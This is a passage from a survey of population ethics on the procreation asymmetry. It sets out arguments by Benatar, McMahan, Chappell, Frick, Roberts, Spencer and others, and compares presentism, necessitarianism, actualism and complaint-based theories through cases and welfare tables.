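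The argument depends mainly on the third and fourth claims, which Benatar defends by arguing that they explain attitudes we already hold. We feel sorry for people who suffer in distant countries, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. We also think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones.

Benatar seems to use a different test for each claim. He counts absent pain as good although nobody benefits, but says absent pleasure isn't bad, since nobody loses. If we judge both by the interests of the person who would have existed, absent pleasure is bad, and if we require that somebody actually be affected, absent pain isn't good. We also don't need his claims to explain our view of procreative duties. That view also makes sense if the good in a possible life can offset the bad in it but gives us no reason to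 create that life, and in that case most births harm nobody.

For his own objection, McMahan imagines two couples who will each have a child unless they get birth control, but there is only enough for one couple. The first couple's child would live for about two years in unremitting pain, with almost no satisfying experiences. The second couple's child would live for at least 80 years and have an unusually good life, but the ordinary pains of those years would add up to slightly more than the other child's pain. The effects on everyone else are equal. If good things have no cancelling weight against bad ones, only the totals of pain matter, so the birth control should go to the second couple. McMahan doubts that even Benatar could accept this.

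Benatar could reply that pain may be worse when concentrated in two years than when spread over 80. But we can change the case so that the second child has the same two years of agony, one more bad afternoon, and then 78 excellent years. It still seems clear that the first couple should get the birth control, and only the good in the second child's life could explain this.

### Choosing between some and none

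Cancelling weight explains why ordinary parents may permissibly have children, but it doesn't give them a reason to, so it is consistent with the claim about reasons. McMahan argues against that claim using the couple choosing between Leo (80 happy years), Nina (60) and no child. If they decide to have a child, they seem to have a reason to choose Leo over Nina. But the good more than cancels the bad in both lives, so if good things could only cancel bad ones, Leo's extra 20 years would make no difference. Good things therefore seem to have some reason-giving weight too.

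Most people would say that this weight is conditional. The couple have a reason to have Leo rather than Nina, but no reason to have Leo rather than nobody. McMahan finds this puzzling because it seems to let a whim produce a reason. If the couple decide on a whim to have a child, Leo's happiness now gives them a reason to create him, though it gave them none before.

In other cases too, we may do nothing, but if we do something, we must do the better thing. In one of Parfit's examples, you can save either one or both of a stranger's arms, and each option requires the same great sacrifice from you. You may decline to help, but if you help, you should save both. This doesn't support the conditional view, because you had a strong reason to save the arms from the start and only the sacrifice excused you. Jonathan Glover observed that a policy of picking the best apples doesn't commit us to picking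 as many as possible. McMahan agrees, but replies that someone with no reason to pick apples at all would have no reason to pick better ones.

He then tries to show that the common view leads to an absurd conclusion. Take two unrelated choices, which different people might face at different times. In the first, a couple will have Nina unless they do something that results in Leo instead. In the second, another couple can have a son, Omar, who would live to 80 and be as happy as Leo, or have no child. McMahan calls this the A–D Comparison, after his labels for having Leo (A) and having Omar (D). Using ">" for "is better than", "=" for "is exactly as good as" and "≥" for "is at least as good as", the argument runs:

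1. Leo > Nina, because he has 20 more good years.
2. Omar = Leo, because their lives are alike in every way that matters.
3. Nobody ≥ Omar, because creating a happy person doesn't make things better.
4. So nobody > Nina.

The conclusion is that having no child would be better than having Nina. But this can't be right, because Nina would have 60 very happy years and her existence would be bad for nobody. McMahan thinks we should give up the third step. He supports this by noting that human extinction appals most of us partly because so many people would never enjoy the good things life could offer.

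One possible reply is that creating Leo matters more than creating Omar because of what would happen otherwise. Having Leo would certainly matter more if a million people would die unless he were born. But here the alternative to Leo is only Nina's life, and the alternative to Omar is no new life. If Leo matters more because his alternative is worse, then Nina's existence is worse than no new life, which is the conclusion we were trying to avoid.

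The first is also a same-number choice, while the second is a different-number choice, which is harder to assess. McMahan replies that this shouldn't matter when the only difference is one additional happy person.

A more powerful objection is that the comparisons may be imprecise. Suppose Marta has offers of a career in music and a career in medicine, and neither is better for her. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in music would make music better. But it may not, because the careers are too different to compare so exactly. Similarly, having nobody may be no worse than having Omar, yet not at least as good. Then the third step fails and the absurd conclusion doesn't follow. Leo's life can be better than Nina's, while neither is better or worse than no new life.

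McMahan is unsure whether the comparisons are imprecise. If they are, the asymmetry is consistent, but its defenders still have to explain why a happy life is too unlike no life for us to rank them, when we can easily rank a miserable life below no life. Vera can avoid the absurd conclusion without appealing to imprecision, because she agrees that Omar's life would make the outcome better. But she still has to explain how the couple's whim gives them a reason to prefer Leo to Nina.

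### The demands of having children

In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell (2016) thinks we see no reason to create happy people because we confuse whether doing so is good with whether it is required. We are sure that nobody has to have children, and conclude that there is nothing good about bringing happy people into existence. The same reasoning would show that there is nothing good about helping the global poor, since we aren't obliged to give them everything we can.

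Chappell argues that we have no duty to procreate because such a duty would be too demanding. Pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than donating a kidney, and the parent must then either raise the child or give it up. Even for people who want children, a duty would intrude on their own decision. A duty not to create miserable people is much less demanding, since no decent person would want a miserable child. The asymmetry between the two duties therefore generally holds, but only because of how human reproduction happens to work.

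To test this, Chappell describes a case in which creating people requires almost no sacrifice. A colony of flourishing people will come into existence in a distant, inaccessible realm unless you eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have a reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong. The case is about preventing happy lives so that the duty involved, like the duty not to create miserable ones, is a duty to refrain from doing something.

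The case is persuasive, but a colony may have value beyond the happiness of its members, such as friendships and a culture. A stricter test would be a case in which eating the apple prevents a single happy hermit from existing. Some people may be less reluctant to eat it in that case, but it is hard to believe that the hermit's whole life counts for nothing against the taste of an apple.

Chappell also considers whether concern for people who already exist supports the asymmetry. Suppose Marta's welfare is close to zero. We can either raise it by a large amount for several decades or create Leo and give him that amount of welfare for as long. It seems clear that we should help Marta. Roberts's view that the loss of never existing doesn't matter morally would explain this. Chappell replies that the case shows only that Leo's benefit counts for less than Marta's.

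Chappell offers two explanations of why it might. The first is that we may think it especially important to help people who are badly off. Marta is badly off, while Leo has no welfare level if we don't create him. If this is the explanation, our preference for Marta should weaken when she is already thriving, and Chappell finds that case less clear. The second is that those who still favour her may think we should be partial to people who exist independently of our choice, much as we are partial to friends.

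This partiality needs a limit. If we discounted the interests of every possible person, we might let a miserable child come into existence to spare Marta a smaller harm. Once the child existed, it would deserve our full concern and we would regret the discount. Chappell suggests that we could discount people's interest in coming to exist without discounting their interest in not existing. This creates an asymmetry, but Leo's happiness still counts for something.

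### Weaker asymmetries

Holtug, too, prefers a weaker claim, and he supports it with a case about the last people on earth. They can repopulate the planet or let humanity end, and they will be equally happy either way. If they repopulate it, billions of people will have happy lives and a few will have miserable ones. If happy lives add nothing to an outcome and miserable lives make it worse, the last people should let humanity end. Holtug instead proposes that preventing a life with a welfare level of, say, −50 is better than creating one at +50. This gives suffering extra weight but allows enough happiness to outweigh it.

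McMahan (2024) defends a similar position about reasons in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, published in the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*. He is replying to Christopher Belshaw, who holds that there is always a reason to prevent suffering but no reason to produce good things unless somebody desires them. Infants can't yet want to go on living, so on Belshaw's view their future pleasures don't offset their pains. Belshaw concludes that, if we consider only the babies themselves, we shouldn't start their lives and should end those that have begun.

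McMahan objects that good things don't need prior desires to matter. Suppose that you could ensure, at no cost, that an infant who reaches the age of 30 will then have a much better life. You have a reason to do it, although the infant can't want it. McMahan keeps a difference between goods and harms but makes it a matter of degree. For goods and harms of the same size, he ranks our reasons from strongest to weakest:

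1. not to inflict a harm that is worse for the victim than the alternative;
2. not to inflict a harm by creating the person who suffers it;
3. to give a benefit that is better for the recipient than the alternative;
4. to give a benefit by creating the person who enjoys it.

The reason not to create someone who would suffer agony is almost as strong as the reason to spare an existing person the same agony, because agony matters about as much whether or not the victim would otherwise have existed. But the reason to create someone who would enjoy a benefit is substantially weaker than the reason to give that benefit to an existing person, because a benefit matters much more if somebody would be worse off without it.

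McMahan admits that this view also has counterintuitive implications. It implies that there is a reason to create happy people just because they would be happy, which most people seem to reject. The strength of that reason is another problem. Many who accept the view think that the reason to have Leo rather than Nina is stronger than the reason to have Leo rather than nobody. But choosing Leo adds 20 years of good life in the first case and 80 in the second, so it is hard to see how they could be right.

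The third implication is the most troubling. If harms count for more than benefits when we create people, the view may imply what Gustaf Arrhenius calls a sadistic conclusion. Suppose benefits have half the weight of harms. A person with 30 units of good and 20 of bad has a life worth living, but the weighted total is 15 − 20 = −5. The total for 21 such people is −105, while the total for one person with 100 units of bad and no good is −100. We would therefore have a stronger reason not to create the 21 people whose lives are worth living than not to create the one whose life contains only suffering.

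McMahan says there are arguments that his view doesn't entail this. One way to avoid it is to give good things their full cancelling weight within each life, as he proposed in 2013, and discount only the good that is left over. Each of the 21 people then has a surplus of 10, which gives a weak reason to create them and no reason not to.

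## Theories that count some people's welfare and not others'

McMahan's discount still gives every possible person's happiness some weight. A more drastic way to defend the asymmetry, or to put Marta ahead of Leo, is to leave some people's welfare out of the calculation altogether. The best-known theories of this kind are:

- presentism, which counts only people alive at the time of the choice;
- necessitarianism, which counts only people who exist whichever option we choose;
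- actualism, which counts only people who have lived, are alive or will live.

In the simplest version of each theory, an act is permissible if no alternative would be better, on balance, for the people who count. Presentism counts only people who exist now. Necessitarianism also counts future people who will exist whatever we do. Actualism counts both groups and anyone else we in fact create, so it leaves out only people who could have existed but never do.

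On presentism and necessitarianism, Leo's welfare doesn't count, so the hospital should operate on Marta. On actualism, his welfare counts only if the hospital pays for the fertility treatment. If it does pay, 140 years of life are better than 80, so it was right to pay. If it operates on Marta instead, only her welfare counts, so it was right to operate.

Leaving some people's welfare out is appealing partly because it protects the living from extreme demands. Thornley gives an example in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, though he rejects such theories. Suppose everyone on earth will have a wonderful life, but we could make our own lives barely worth living in order to create a vast number of people whose lives would also be barely worth living. On the total view, we must do this if the number is large enough, but on presentism and necessitarianism we must not, because only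 the loss to us counts.

### A miserable child, a happy child and a leak of toxic waste

Suppose one couple can have a child whose welfare would be −50, and another couple can have a child whose welfare would be 80. Each couple could instead have no child, and neither couple's choice would affect anyone else's welfare. In a third case, a government can bury toxic waste cheaply instead of safely. This would save every living taxpayer a little money, but in a hundred years the waste would leak and make thousands of people seriously ill, though their lives would still be worth living.

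We should consider two versions of the waste case, because large policies tend to change who is born. In one version, the same people live a century from now whatever the government does. In the other, burying the waste cheaply leads to entirely different people being alive then.

| | Presentism | Necessitarianism | Actualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the miserable child | no reason against | no reason against | wrong if the couple do it, permissible if they don't |
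| Having the happy child | no reason for | no reason for | required if the couple do it, optional if they don't |
| Cheap burial, same people either way | no reason against | strong reason against | strong reason against |
| Cheap burial, different people | no reason against | no reason against | required if the government does it, wrong if it doesn't |

The entries for actualism assume that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer defends this assumption in the same way as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz.

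Presentism does worst. The people who will fall ill aren't alive yet, so it requires cheap burial even if the saving for today's taxpayers is small. Their distance in time is irrelevant, since a child conceived tomorrow doesn't count either. Presentism also has the strange implication that their child's agony gives the first couple no reason to avoid conceiving the child, but an overwhelming reason to relieve the agony once the child is alive.

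Necessitarianism gives the right answer about the waste as long as the same people will be born either way. It gives no direct reason against having the miserable child, because the child won't exist if the couple decide not to have it. Presentists and necessitarians can point out that such a child usually causes its parents great distress, but this objection depends on whether anybody else minds, and in this case nobody does.

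Necessitarianism also fails when a policy changes who will exist. Pummer describes a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now. From two centuries onwards, however, trillions of people would have much higher welfare than the different trillions who would live if we carried on as usual. Each of these future groups would exist under only one of the options, so a necessitarian counts neither and has to reject the policy because of the slight loss to people alive now.

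One way to repair these theories is to count the people they leave out if and only if their lives would be bad. Thornley supports this with the case of Nikita, who makes people who count slightly worse off to prevent a huge number of awful lives. Her act seems right, but it is wrong if those lives don't matter. The repair gives the correct answer about the miserable child, but only by assuming the asymmetry, so it can't explain why the asymmetry is true.

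The repaired theories also have to address choices that would create both good and bad lives. Holtug's last people on earth could repopulate the planet with billions of happy people and a few miserable ones. On what Thornley calls very hard views, they must let humanity end. On hard views, they may repopulate the planet only if the happy lives are good enough and doing so doesn't make them worse off. On soft views, they may do so even if it makes them somewhat worse off, but none of these views requires them to.

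Another revision, the "wide" view, deals with policies that change who is born. Wide views match people in one outcome with different people in the other and treat each pair as one person. The people who fall ill after cheap burial then have healthier counterparts under safe burial, so their illness counts as a loss. But safe burial isn't better for any of the people who would fall ill, since under it they would never exist. This makes it hard for a defender of wide views to keep the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone.

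### How an act can be wrong only if we do it

Actualism seems to avoid the worst of these problems. It counts people regardless of when they live, and it counts the miserable child if the couple have one. Parsons (2002), in *Axiological actualism*, proposes ranking states of affairs solely by how good they are for actual people, so if the second couple don't have their happy child, nobody has missed out. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, traces a similar restriction to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wanted to avoid recognising merely possible people.

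Actualism faces a problem because who actually exists depends on what we do. If the first couple have the miserable child, the child counts, and they have acted wrongly. If they don't, the child never exists, so having the child would not have been worse for anyone who counts. Actualism then implies that the couple did nothing wrong by not having the child, but also that having the child would have been permissible. It is hard to believe that whether it is wrong to create a life of agony depends on whether we actually create it.

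Actualism can make it impossible to act rightly. Suppose you must create either Ivo, whose welfare would be −20, or Jana, whose welfare would be −50, and nobody else is affected.

1. If you create Ivo, he exists and Jana doesn't, so only he counts.
2. Creating Jana would have been better for Ivo, because he would never have existed. So creating Ivo was wrong, and you should have created Jana.
3. If you create Jana instead, only she counts.
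4. Creating Ivo would have been better for her. So creating Jana was wrong, and you should have created Ivo.

You know before choosing that whichever child you create, you should have created the other one. Caspar Hare, whom Spencer quotes, says that in this position you are "weakly fated to do what you ought not to do". There is always a permissible option, but it is the one you didn't take. The theory also implies that if you create Ivo, you should instead have created someone whose life would have been far worse.

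Krister Bykvist raises a related problem about making decisions. To find out whether an act is permissible, an actualist may first need to know whether she will do it. But if she already knows that, she has nothing left to decide.

Gustafsson raises a different objection by presenting a case in which a utilitarian who counts only actual people has to make choices that are worse for everyone who counts than the opposite choices. This is awkward for a theory whose point is to do what is best for those people.

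### Weak and strong actualism

In *Voices from another world*, Caspar Hare (2007) calls the theory we have considered so far "strong actualism". It evaluates every option by the welfare of the people who actually exist. He contrasts it with "weak actualism", which evaluates each option by the welfare of the people who *would* exist if we chose that option.

On weak actualism, having the miserable child is wrong because, if the couple had the child, it would exist and be worse off for existing. Having the happy child is permissible because nothing else would have been better for that child, and having no child is permissible because there would then be nobody who could have been better off. So weak actualism supports both halves of the asymmetry, and its verdicts don't depend on what we actually do.

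Weak actualism handles Ivo and Jana less well. Creating Ivo is wrong when we consider Ivo's welfare, and creating Jana is wrong when we consider Jana's, so both options are wrong whatever you do. In *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) regard this as a serious problem. They also think the name "weak actualism" is misleading, because the view doesn't evaluate options by the welfare of actual people.

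Spencer is less troubled by the idea that both options are wrong. He rejects weak actualism because of what it implies about happy children. If the couple have the child, he thinks that they should be glad they did and that not having it would have been wrong. If they don't, they have nothing to regret. The couple are therefore required to have the happy child only if they do have it, so nobody ever violates the requirement.

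Broome thinks it quite implausible that what we ought to do depends on what we do. Spencer replies with a case in which you can adopt one of two children and would do slightly more good by adopting the second. If parents may give their own child a smaller benefit rather than give a stranger's child a larger one, adopting the first child is permissible if you do it, because that child is then yours. But if you adopt the second, adopting the first would not have been permissible, because it would have meant doing less good for a child who wasn't yours.

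Spencer rejects any permission that disappears when we use it, such as strong actualism's permission to have the miserable child. He compares it to the belief that I would be a good politician. The evidence may suggest that I would be, but believing it may itself be strong evidence that I wouldn't. In that case I'm not entitled to the belief, however good the evidence was before I formed it.

His alternative, stable actualism, requires an option to pass two tests. It must be best, or equal best, for the people who actually exist, and also for the people who would exist if we chose it. If any options pass both tests, only those are permissible. Having the miserable child always fails the second test, so it is always wrong.

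With Ivo and Jana, neither option passes, and Spencer offers two ways to complete the theory. On hardline actualism, both options are wrong. On hierarchical actualism, we should minimise "regret", which is how much better we could have done for the people who would exist under an option. If never existing has a value of zero, the regret is 20 for creating Ivo and 50 for creating Jana, so we should create Ivo.

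Neither version explains why Ada's parents should have waited. On stable actualism, they were required to have her if they had her, and would have been required to have the happier child if they had waited. Spencer accepts this result. If it is permissible to have Ada and permissible not to have the happier child, he finds it puzzling that doing both should be wrong. But he acknowledges that anyone who is more confident that the couple should have waited can use the same reasoning to reject the asymmetry.

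Daniel Cohen keeps strong actualism but adds a separate rule for decisions. He suggests that wrongness comes in degrees, and that you should choose the option you expect to be least wrong if you choose it. Under this rule, you should create Ivo. Campbell and Kaczmarek object that you would still know that you were doing something wrong and that creating Jana would have been right.

### The Parent Trap

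Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that strong actualism, weak actualism and both of Spencer's theories share a deeper fault. Their example is Wilma, who has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. She wants a child so much that even a miserable one would make her better off. She could take a cure before conceiving, and her daughter Pebbles would then be happy, but the cure would be very expensive and would damage Wilma's health.

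| | Wilma | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | never exists |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, only she counts, and her welfare is 10 when it would have been 12 if she had Pebbles without the cure. So staying childless is wrong. If she has Pebbles without the cure, both of them count, and their total welfare is 11 when it would have been 12 with the cure. So that is wrong too. Wilma can avoid acting wrongly only by taking the cure and having Pebbles, although this leaves her far worse off than if she had stayed childless.

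This is a bad result for theories meant to explain why nobody has to create happy people. It arises because the misery Pebbles would have suffered doesn't count if Wilma stays childless. Having a miserable child then looks like an acceptable alternative, and staying childless seems to be a mistake by comparison.

A defender might say that Wilma is allowed to give extra weight to her own welfare. Campbell and Kaczmarek reply that the problem remains if a stranger makes the choice and it affects Wilma's welfare in the same way. The theories require the stranger to create Pebbles and leave Wilma at 2.

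They also try two new ways of completing Spencer's theory for cases where no option passes both of his tests. One makes every option permissible. The other makes an option permissible if the alternative that shows it to be a mistake is itself a mistake. Both allow Wilma to stay childless, because the alternative that would have been better for her was to have a miserable child.

But suppose there is no cure, and Wilma can either stay childless or have a child whose life would be hellish. Having the child would make Wilma very slightly better off. Staying childless is then a mistake if we consider only Wilma, and having the child is a mistake if we consider them both. So each option is a mistake only by comparison with another mistake. If Wilma has the child, both of the new theories imply that she acted permissibly, which is absurd. Campbell and Kaczmarek leave open whether some other version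 could succeed. They note that theories on which we should minimise harm, such as Roberts's, do let Wilma stay childless in the original case.

### Beginning a life and finishing it

In *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Earl (2017) tries to reconcile actualism with the asymmetry by revising the asymmetry. He starts with a dilemma in which half of the asymmetry is false whether or not actualism is true. If actualism is true, a child we haven't yet created doesn't count, so its future misery is no reason not to create it. If actualism is false, merely possible people count, so their future happiness is a reason to create them.

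The first half of the dilemma relies on treating a child as merely possible until we create it. On Caspar Hare's definition of strong actualism, a miserable child we are going to create already counts, because it will exist. Earl's argument applies more directly to necessitarianism, and he says he could restate it in terms of whether a person's existence depends on our choice.

Earl thinks the word "create" covers too much. He imagines Anjali, who knows that any child she conceives in the next six months would have a miserable life. She conceives anyway, because she wants the experience of discovering that she is pregnant, and has an abortion in the first trimester, as she had planned. Her conduct may be open to criticism, but nobody has suffered a miserable life or been at serious risk of one. So Earl replaces the asymmetry with two narrower claims:

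1. If a person would be miserable, that is a strong reason not to *finish* creating them.
2. If a person would be happy, that is no reason to *begin* creating them.

An actualist can accept the first claim because, by the time a pregnancy is well advanced, there is an actual individual whose welfare can count. They can accept the second because nobody exists to benefit before the process begins.

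Earl's solution has implications for abortion. If a fetus's future misery is a strong reason to end a pregnancy, then by the same reasoning its future happiness seems to be a strong reason to continue one. Earl accepts this, but says that other reasons may outweigh it and that a woman's right to control her own body may exempt her from acting on it. His solution also works only if we can stop the process once it has begun.

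In another of Earl's cases, a scientist with only moments to live has built a machine that will combine a sperm and an egg and gestate the embryo until birth. Nobody else knows about the machine, and the resulting person would certainly be miserable. When the scientist decides whether to switch it on, there is no individual whose creation he could refuse to finish, so Earl's first claim gives him no reason to leave it off.

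Earl replies that the case is extremely improbable, and that consistent principles are worth having even if they can't explain our reaction to it. He also suggests that switching on the machine could be wrong for other reasons, such as that it adds unnecessary suffering to the universe. But if adding unnecessary suffering is a reason not to switch on the machine, it is also a reason not to conceive a miserable child. An actualist would then have to explain why suffering counts before there is anyone to suffer it, but happiness doesn't count before there is anyone to enjoy it.

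## Theories on which a person's claims depend on her existing

Presentists, necessitarians and actualists all begin by deciding whose welfare counts. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, thinks they revise the wrong part of the total view. They still assume that if a person's welfare counts at all, we have a reason to bring it about. Frick counts everyone's welfare but changes the kind of reason it gives us. On his approach and several related ones, people can have claims on us, or complaints against us, only in outcomes in which they exist.

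This seems to lead straight to the procreation asymmetry. If a couple have a child whose life is agony, the child can complain about it, but if they never have Leo, nobody exists to complain about missing 80 happy years.

### Making promises and keeping them

Suppose your neighbour would like you to walk her dog tomorrow. If you promise to do it, you have a reason to do it. If you know you will be away, you have a reason not to promise. But the fact that you could keep the promise isn't a reason to make it. Nobody thinks we should make more promises just so that we can keep more of them. Frick argues that having children works in the same way:

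| | Promising | Having a child |
|---|---|---|
| You would be bound to fail | reason not to promise | reason not to have a miserable child |
| You would succeed | no reason to promise | no reason to have a happy child |
| You have already done it | reason to keep the promise | reason to make the child's life go well |

He thinks many other values have this structure. We have strong reasons to make people free, but none to create extra people so that they can be free. If justice gave us a reason to create people who would treat one another justly, no society could be perfectly just, because it could always add more of them.

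Frick points out that creating a miserable life seems about as bad as making an existing life miserable, while creating a happy life seems far less important than making an existing person happy. The view that harms generally matter more than benefits might seem simpler, but it wouldn't explain this difference.

His argument that there is no reason to create happy people has four steps:

1. It matters whether people are happy only because the people themselves matter.
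2. People matter because of properties they have, such as the ability to choose their own ends.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. So if Leo never exists, it doesn't matter that he isn't happy.

Frick concludes that if it doesn't matter that Leo isn't happy, the couple had no reason to create him for the sake of his happiness. A defender of the total view can accept the first three steps and still resist this conclusion. If the couple do have Leo, he will matter, and his happiness will be good for him. The argument may show that his absence would be no loss, but it less clearly rules out a gain from creating him.

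There is also a puzzle about misery. If our reasons to care about a child's welfare depend on the child's existing, what reason do the parents have, before they conceive, not to create a miserable one? Frick's answer turns on what exactly is conditional. Compare two principles:

- *Narrow scope:* if I create a child, I have a reason to give it a life worth living.
- *Wide scope:* I have a reason to make sure that, if I create a child, its life is worth living.

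On the narrow-scope principle, the parents have no reason of this kind until they create the child. If nobody can make the child's life worth living, by then it is too late, and they have a reason to do something impossible. On the wide-scope principle, they already have a reason, and they can comply with it either by having a child whose life is worth living or by having no child. When misery is unavoidable, they can comply only by having no child. When the child would be happy, they can comply either way, so they have no reason to prefer having the child. Similarly, someone without an oxygen mask has a reason not to climb Everest, but owning a mask isn't a reason to climb it.

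This shows how both halves of the asymmetry could be true. It is less clear whether it explains why creating the miserable child is wrong. Frick acknowledges that his standards are asymmetrical from the start, since we have reasons to avoid failing them but none to create something that would meet them. Relying on this alone would beg the question, so he needs the four-step argument to show separately that we have no reason to create happy people. Without the standards, the obvious explanation is that the child would be in agony, which is bad for whoever suffers it. But we can equally say that Leo would enjoy happiness, which is good for whoever enjoys it.

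### Losses and complaints

Melinda Roberts gets a similar result by looking at losses. In her theory, people suffer a loss whenever we could have made them better off. Since she gives people who never exist a welfare of zero, Leo loses 80 if the couple don't have him, and a miserable child at −50 loses 50 by existing. On the view she calls Variabilism, a loss matters fully if the person exists in the outcome where it occurs, and otherwise not at all. The miserable child's loss therefore matters, while Leo's loss from never existing doesn't. But if the couple have Leo and leave him worse off than they could have, that loss matters as much as anyone else's.

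Variabilism concerns which losses matter. To turn it into a rule for choosing, we can add up the losses that matter, which I will treat as complaints, and pick the option with the smallest total. A person's complaint under an option is

complaint = best level available to that person − level under this option

if the person exists under that option, and zero otherwise. An option in which the person never exists counts as level zero when we work out the best level available.

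Suppose a couple can have no child, have Leo and give him a 60-year life, or have Leo and give him an 80-year life.

| One possible person | Level | Best available to him | Complaint | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | never exists | 80 | 0 | permissible |
| Leo lives to 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 | wrong |
| Leo lives to 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | permissible |

The couple needn't have Leo, but if they do, they must give him the longer life. Now suppose the 60-year life would be Nina's instead.

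| Two possible people | Level | Best available to that person | Complaint | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | neither exists | – | 0 | permissible |
| Nina lives to 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | permissible |
| Leo lives to 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | permissible |

Nina has no complaint because she could not have had a longer life, and Leo has none because he never exists if the couple have her. So the couple may have either child.

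The rule deals well with some of the cases that trouble actualists. On this rule, as on hierarchical actualism, you should create Ivo rather than Jana. The rule also permits Wilma to stay childless, which gives her a complaint of 2 because she could have had 12 instead of 10. If she has Pebbles without the cure, Pebbles has a complaint of 11, and if she takes the cure, her own complaint is 10.

Adding up complaints also helps when comparing the options two at a time would lead us in a circle. Pummer describes a choice, which Parfit once put to Larry Temkin, between three pairs of people:

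| | Amy | Bobby | Carley | Total complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | never exists | 50 |
| B | never exists | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 50 | never exists | 100 | 50 |

Amy has a complaint about C because A is available, Bobby has one about A because B is available, and Carley has one about B because C is available. If an option is wrong whenever another option beats it, all three are wrong. If we should instead minimise the total complaint, all three are permissible, which is more plausible.

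The rule does worse when someone's life could easily have been better. Suppose Marta is also affected:

| | Marta | Leo | Total complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child | 70 | never exists | 5 |
| Leo has the shorter life | 75 | 60 | 20 |
| Leo has the longer life | 65 | 80 | 10 |

Here the couple must have no child, even though giving Leo the shorter life would be better for Marta than having no child, and Leo would have 60 happy years. They may not give him that life because he would have a complaint about the missing 20 years. Pummer cites several philosophers, including Joe Horton, who have raised problems of this kind.

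Part of the trouble is that these theories use "harm" in a technical sense. In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, Thornley (writing online as EJT, 2024) imagines that you can give a stranger £0, £10 or £11. If you give £10, you leave the stranger worse off than you could have, but you haven't harmed them in the ordinary sense. Leo's complaint about a happy life of 60 years may be more like the stranger's complaint about the missing pound than like a victim's complaint about an injury.

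### Desires, beliefs and foreseen value

Frick and Roberts both explain the procreation asymmetry with claims about people. Li, in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, suggests that the asymmetry may have little to do with people in particular, because desires and beliefs show the same pattern.

Mary has no desire for a certain drug, but if she tries it, she will crave it every morning. If she won't be able to get more, that is a reason not to try it. If a dealer offers her an unlimited free supply, she can be sure of satisfying the craving, but that doesn't seem to be a reason to acquire it. Li thinks Mary would have a reason to avoid an unsatisfied craving even if it wouldn't be unpleasant.

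Jane is considering buying a book about how much a cloud weighs, and she knows she will believe whatever it says. If the bookseller tells her the book is wrong, she has a reason not to buy it, even though she will have forgotten the warning by the time she reads it. But if he tells her the book is right, this alone doesn't seem to be a reason to buy it. She has no interest in how much clouds weigh, and there are countless other truths she could learn.

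Li derives all three asymmetries from one principle, the Foreseen Value Asymmetry. Under this principle, if an act *would* make things worse were we to do it, that is a reason not to do it. If an act would make things better were we to do it, but not doing it wouldn't actually be worse, we have no reason to do it.

To apply this to children, Li combines it with the actualist way of ranking outcomes:

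| | If the couple have the child | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Miserable child | having it is worse than not having it | neither is better |
| Happy child | having it is better than not having it | neither is better |

In the top row, having the child would make things worse, so the couple have a reason not to. In the bottom row, not having the child wouldn't actually be worse, so they have no reason to have it. These reasons are the same whatever the couple do, which removes one of the main objections to actualism. The theory also explains why parents can be glad they had a happy child, while people who chose to have none needn't regret their choice.

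Li tentatively defends the principle itself by arguing that we shouldn't be able to create reasons for our own actions by performing them. He compares this to money laundering. A government agency shouldn't have the power to authorise its own activities after the fact, but it can have the power to restrict them. The comparison seems less apt when the couple know beforehand that Leo would be happy, because they aren't inventing an excuse for something they have already done. His happiness would also be just as real as the misery that counts against having the other child.

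The parallels may also have other explanations. Mary may have no reason to acquire the craving because satisfying it wouldn't be worth anything to her, whereas Leo's life would contain friendships and pleasures as well as satisfied desires. Li allows that the three asymmetries might have different explanations, but thinks that a shared explanation would make each of them more credible.

### The worse-off of two different people

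The couple's choice between Nina, who would live 60 years, and Leo, who would live 80, is a harder test. Most people think that if the couple have a child, they should have Leo. But if they have Nina, she has no complaint, and on Variabilism there is no loss that matters. Combining Li's principle with actualism doesn't help, because if the couple have Nina, she exists and having Leo instead would not have been better for her.

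Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, traces the difficulty to the contrast that makes complaint theories attractive. On these theories, we have a reason to avoid complaints but no reason to make people grateful. Nina would have no complaint and, if anything, would have reason to be grateful.

A *narrow* person-affecting view permits the couple to have Nina, while a *wide* one requires them to have Leo if they have either child. The simplest way to make a complaint theory wide is to treat Nina and Leo as one person, as wide views treat the people in the toxic waste case. Nina's complaint is then 20, but again it is hard to say whose complaint this is.

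Parfit's later view is wide in another way. According to *On Parfit's Wide Dual Principle*, he came to think he had overlooked one of two ways of benefiting people. His later view includes existential benefits in the comparison, so it can count Leo's 80 years as a greater benefit to him than Nina's 60 would be to her. This means giving up the idea that a person's claims depend on her existing.

Frick tries to keep that idea. He points out that we can meet a standard to different degrees. If you promise to collect a friend from the station at noon, arriving two minutes late is better than arriving an hour late. Similarly, if the couple are going to have Leo, they have a reason to give him the longer of his possible lives. Frick extends this to choices between people. If we are going to meet one of two standards of the same kind, he argues, we have a reason to choose the one we would meet more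 fully. Since the couple would meet the standard for Leo's life more fully than the standard for Nina's, they should have Leo.

Pummer doubts that the standards are of the same kind in a way that could support this conclusion, because there is no objection to having Nina from any particular person's point of view. The comparison with promises strengthens his doubt. If you have to promise one of two friends a lift, you should choose the one you can collect on time, since the other would be left waiting. Nina wouldn't be let down like that, because she would have the best life she could have had.

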